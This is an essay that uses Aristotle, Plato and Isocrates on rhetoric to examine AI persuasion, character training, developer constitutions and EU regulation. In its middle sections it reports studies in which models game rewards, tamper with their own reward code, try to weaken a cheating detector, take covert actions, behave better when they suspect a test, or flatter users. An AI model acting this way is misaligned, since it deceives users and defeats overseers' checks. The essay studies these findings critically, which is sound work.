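Aristotle gives a more general form of the boxing defence (*Rhetoric* 1355b2–7). He admits that someone who uses the power of speech unjustly can do great harm, but so can someone who misuses strength, health, wealth or the command of an army. He says every good thing except virtue has this drawback, especially the most useful things. The Roman teacher Quintilian later mocked the critics of rhetoric by suggesting that people should also give up eating, since food sometimes makes them ill.

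This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that whatever can do harm is bad, but Barney doubts that Plato's attack on rhetoric relied on that principle. A thing can be good in the ordinary sense if by its nature it normally benefits people, even though some people abuse it. Plato's complaint in the *Gorgias* is that rhetoric normally does harm, because it is passed off as knowledge of justice. A defender has to show what rhetoric does when nobody is abusing it.

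For a chatbot, that means looking at ordinary use as well as criminal use. A fraudster who asks a model for a convincing letter from a bank is like the violent boxer. By contrast, the shopping chatbot that claimed products had features they lacked was working normally and answering customers' honest questions.

Aristotle puts the moral difference in the speaker's purpose. A person is a sophist because he chooses to use bad arguments, not because he is able to construct them (1355b17–18). Aristotle notes that Greek has separate names for honest and dishonest arguers in dialectic, which is argument by question and answer, but calls both kinds of public speaker a *rhētōr*. Hill (1981) reports in *The Amorality of Aristotle's Rhetoric* that most commentators read the treatise as morally neutral, while a minority find a moral commitment in it. The minority can cite Aristotle's remark that nobody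 should persuade people of what is wrong.

If persuasive skill is neutral, a developer can't remove only the part that could do harm. A model that can explain to a frightened patient why an operation is worth having can also argue that it isn't. Developers therefore try to influence what the model uses the skill for.

### Shoes and shoemaking

In *Sophistical Refutations* (183b36–184a8), Aristotle complains that Gorgias and other earlier teachers of argument gave pupils finished speeches to memorize. He says this training was quick but unsystematic, because it gave pupils the products of the art rather than the art itself. He compares such a teacher to a man who promises to teach a way of preventing sore feet, then gives his pupils shoes of every kind without teaching them how to make shoes or where to buy leather.

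Training a model to imitate demonstrations can fail to teach it the skill they show, much as giving a pupil shoes fails to teach shoemaking. In the study of British political opinion, models that imitated persuasive conversations became hardly any more persuasive. But a model also picks up patterns that its examples share, and can use them to answer a request that none of the examples covered, as if the pupil had worked out shoemaking by handling enough shoes. Because the examples share many patterns, the model may learn one that nobody meant to teach.

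*Open Character Training* (2025) describes a way of choosing examples so that they teach a character. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers write down the traits they want, such as being deeply caring.
2. They tell a teacher model that it is a named assistant with a deep desire to express those traits. They also write the first words of its private reasoning for it, a statement that it wants its reply to match its traits.
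3. The teacher answers many requests in character, and the student model answers the same requests in its usual way.
4. The student trains on the pairs to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. It never sees the instructions or the reasoning, only the requests and the replies.
5. The student then writes about its own character and talks with copies of itself, and trains on the results.

The researchers used about six million tokens for each combination of model and character. The resulting characters were harder to dislodge with hostile requests than characters created by instructions alone.

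This is close to Isocrates' idea that students learn from the teacher's example. But Isocrates claimed to live by what he taught, while this teacher plays a character that the researchers wrote. One of their eleven characters was malevolent, and the same method taught that one too. Character training is therefore as neutral as Aristotle's rhetoric, and how the model turns out depends on who writes the list of traits.

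### Principles with reasons

Developers have also moved from rules towards explanations. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles it had used to train its Claude models with a long document addressed mainly to Claude itself. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand *why* they should behave in certain ways if they are to use good judgment in new situations.

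In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Ideally, Claude would understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself, and to know what to do in cases they don't cover. Anthropic still keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It compares Claude to an experienced professional whom people trust to work without a checklist.

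That is nearly Isocrates' objection to teaching speech like the alphabet. The document also gives a reason he didn't have: narrow lessons can spread. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about the person.

The constitution treats flattery similarly. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads this work at Anthropic, makes a case that Plato's doctor could also have made to the children. She says that it is all right to tell people something hard to hear, and that doing so without harshness is a way of caring for them.

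OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. When it announced the change, it said it was exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

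According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it uses the constitution to create artificial training data, so the reasons in the document reach the model partly as more examples, some of which may discuss those reasons. Whether the model has learned the art itself or only more examples of it depends on how it behaves in situations unlike those examples.

### Do lessons spread?

Training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect was much weaker on a wider set of questions.

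The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but this time the user requested it for teaching a security class. That model did not become malicious. Both models had practised the same skill, and only the apparent purpose differed. This is good support for Aristotle's view that purpose matters separately from ability, even if the models have no intentions. The text around the code implied a harmful author in one case and a helpful one in the other, and each model seems to have learned that as well as the code.

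Cheating on tests can spread in the same way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12% of the time. Preference training on ordinary chat requests made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks.

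One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. People make a similar distinction when they teach a child to bluff at cards, and few children conclude from it that they are liars.

Training a model to flatter can also lead to worse behavior that it was never trained in, though the measured effect is tiny. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with users' politics, then for more serious faults such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a chance to rewrite the program that calculated its own reward, which they had never trained it to do. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a version without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

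There is also fairly strong evidence that good lessons carry over to new situations, but it is harder to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to read a set of principles against covert action and reason about them before acting. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Wei and colleagues got a much weaker result from explaining the rules to their prosecutor model, but they were also rewarding it for persuasion, which could reward ignoring the explanation.

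But o3 also noted more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that it behaved better when it thought so. In the *Republic* (359d–360c), Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who found a ring that made him invisible and used it to seduce the queen and murder the king. Glaucon says that nobody can tell a just man from an unjust one until both have such a ring. Similarly, a model that behaves well because it suspects a test hasn't yet shown how it would behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

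### What the rules cover

Laws and company policies mostly treat persuasion as something a bad actor might misuse. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) listed persuasion among the dangers the company watches for in new models. The 2025 version removed it and left the matter to the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 added harmful manipulation, the risk that someone could use a model to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale where the stakes are high.

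The European Union's AI Act regulates what a system does to people. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

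Gorgias would have disliked this law, because it applies to a system's suppliers as well as its users. The Act's preamble adds that neither needs to have intended the harm for the law to apply. If a model learned a manipulative technique from its raters' feedback, its developer could still argue that nobody had adopted the technique "purposefully". That argument is much weaker once the developer's own tests have revealed the technique.

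The condition of significant harm excludes many cases. If a chatbot talks a shopper into buying an unsuitable television, she has made a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, but a court might think the loss too small. A chatbot that flatters someone during a family quarrel could do more damage, and the preamble counts harm that builds up over time, but the victim would have to trace the harm to the chatbot. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) goes further in one respect, by listing harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess if they sign its safety chapter.

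### Armies of arguers

Rules against manipulation don't cover a model that persuades people with sound arguments. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna thinks such a model could still be a problem. He compares persuasive AI to the sophists, as an arguer for hire that will defend any conclusion without believing it. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one person can think of them all, so people depend on a common stock of arguments that others supply. McKenna calls this the "marketplace of arguments".

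People come up with new arguments slowly, but a company with a powerful AI model could produce an enormous number in minutes. Only a few companies can afford to build such a model, so they could decide which side of a question people hear most about, even if every argument were honest and the companies meant well.

McKenna's argument doesn't depend on AI being better at persuasion than people. He doubted that it would ever be much better, because people are naturally on guard against being misled. AI models have since beaten champion debaters in a 2026 contest, so his doubt is out of date and his worry is more pressing.

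His claim about cost has held up less well. In the study of British political opinion, a small openly available model matched a version of GPT-4o once it had a reward model to choose its replies. If many groups can do this, a few companies will find it harder to control which arguments are available, but more people will be able to misuse the skill. Models also argue either side when asked, so someone who asks for both could hear a wider range of arguments than before, though most people probably don't ask.

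McKenna adds that agreeing on rules wouldn't end the argument. Suppose everyone accepted that AI may persuade people only of what is true. A health authority that used a chatbot to recommend a new vaccine would think it had kept the rule, but people who distrusted the vaccine would disagree. Isocrates could say that he taught only the virtue everybody recognises, but a developer that trains values into a model for the whole world will find fewer values that everybody recognises.

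A flood of unreliable arguments could also harm people who never believe a false one. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. If persuasive but unreliable arguments became common, people would have reason to doubt anything they had come to believe through argument, just as someone who learns that half the banknotes in her town are forged has reason to doubt the one in her purse, even if it is genuine.

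### When the teacher keeps the pupil

The boxing defence depends on the pupil deciding for himself to hit his father after he has left the school, when the trainer can't stop him and gains nothing from it. Isocrates' pupils were likewise beyond his control once they sailed home to Sicily or the Black Sea.

A developer that runs its own chatbot keeps control of it, unlike a teacher whose pupil has left. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer collects the fees, can study how the model's answers go wrong, and can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update. When the model misleads an honest user, only the developer is left to blame. McKenna assumes that AI systems have no intentions, so he attributes the intentions behind their persuasion to the companies that provide them. Banning a model would punish only its owner, whereas a city could punish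 the boxer himself by exiling him.

Isocrates' excuse that some pupils have bad natures doesn't help AI developers much either. A developer chooses the text that a model learns from before it is trained how to behave. No Greek teacher had nearly as much control over what his pupils were like when they arrived, even though the developer didn't write the text and can't foresee everything the model will learn from it.

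The developer also can't excuse misuse as too rare to predict. Suppose 900 million people each have one conversation a week with a chatbot, and it gives seriously manipulative advice in one conversation in a million. No school of rhetoric could have claimed so low a rate, but it still means about 900 cases a week. The product's benefits may well justify it, as they do for cars, but the developer knows these cases will happen and has to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

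The defence still partly holds where a third person misuses the skill. If a fraudster lies to a chatbot about why he wants a letter, most of the blame is his. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is closer to Gorgias, since it can't recall the model or see what people do with it. But it knows this before the release, so it is also like the man deciding whether to hand over the weapon without knowing which of his friends has gone mad.

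Late in the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that a keeper of donkeys, horses or oxen is a bad one if the animals didn't kick, butt or bite when he took them over but do all three by the time he has finished (516a). He uses this test against Pericles, who he says left the Athenians wilder than he found them. The test is harsh on Pericles, who was one influence among many on a free people. It suits an AI developer better, because the developer decides what happens in each stage of training and can compare the model before and after.
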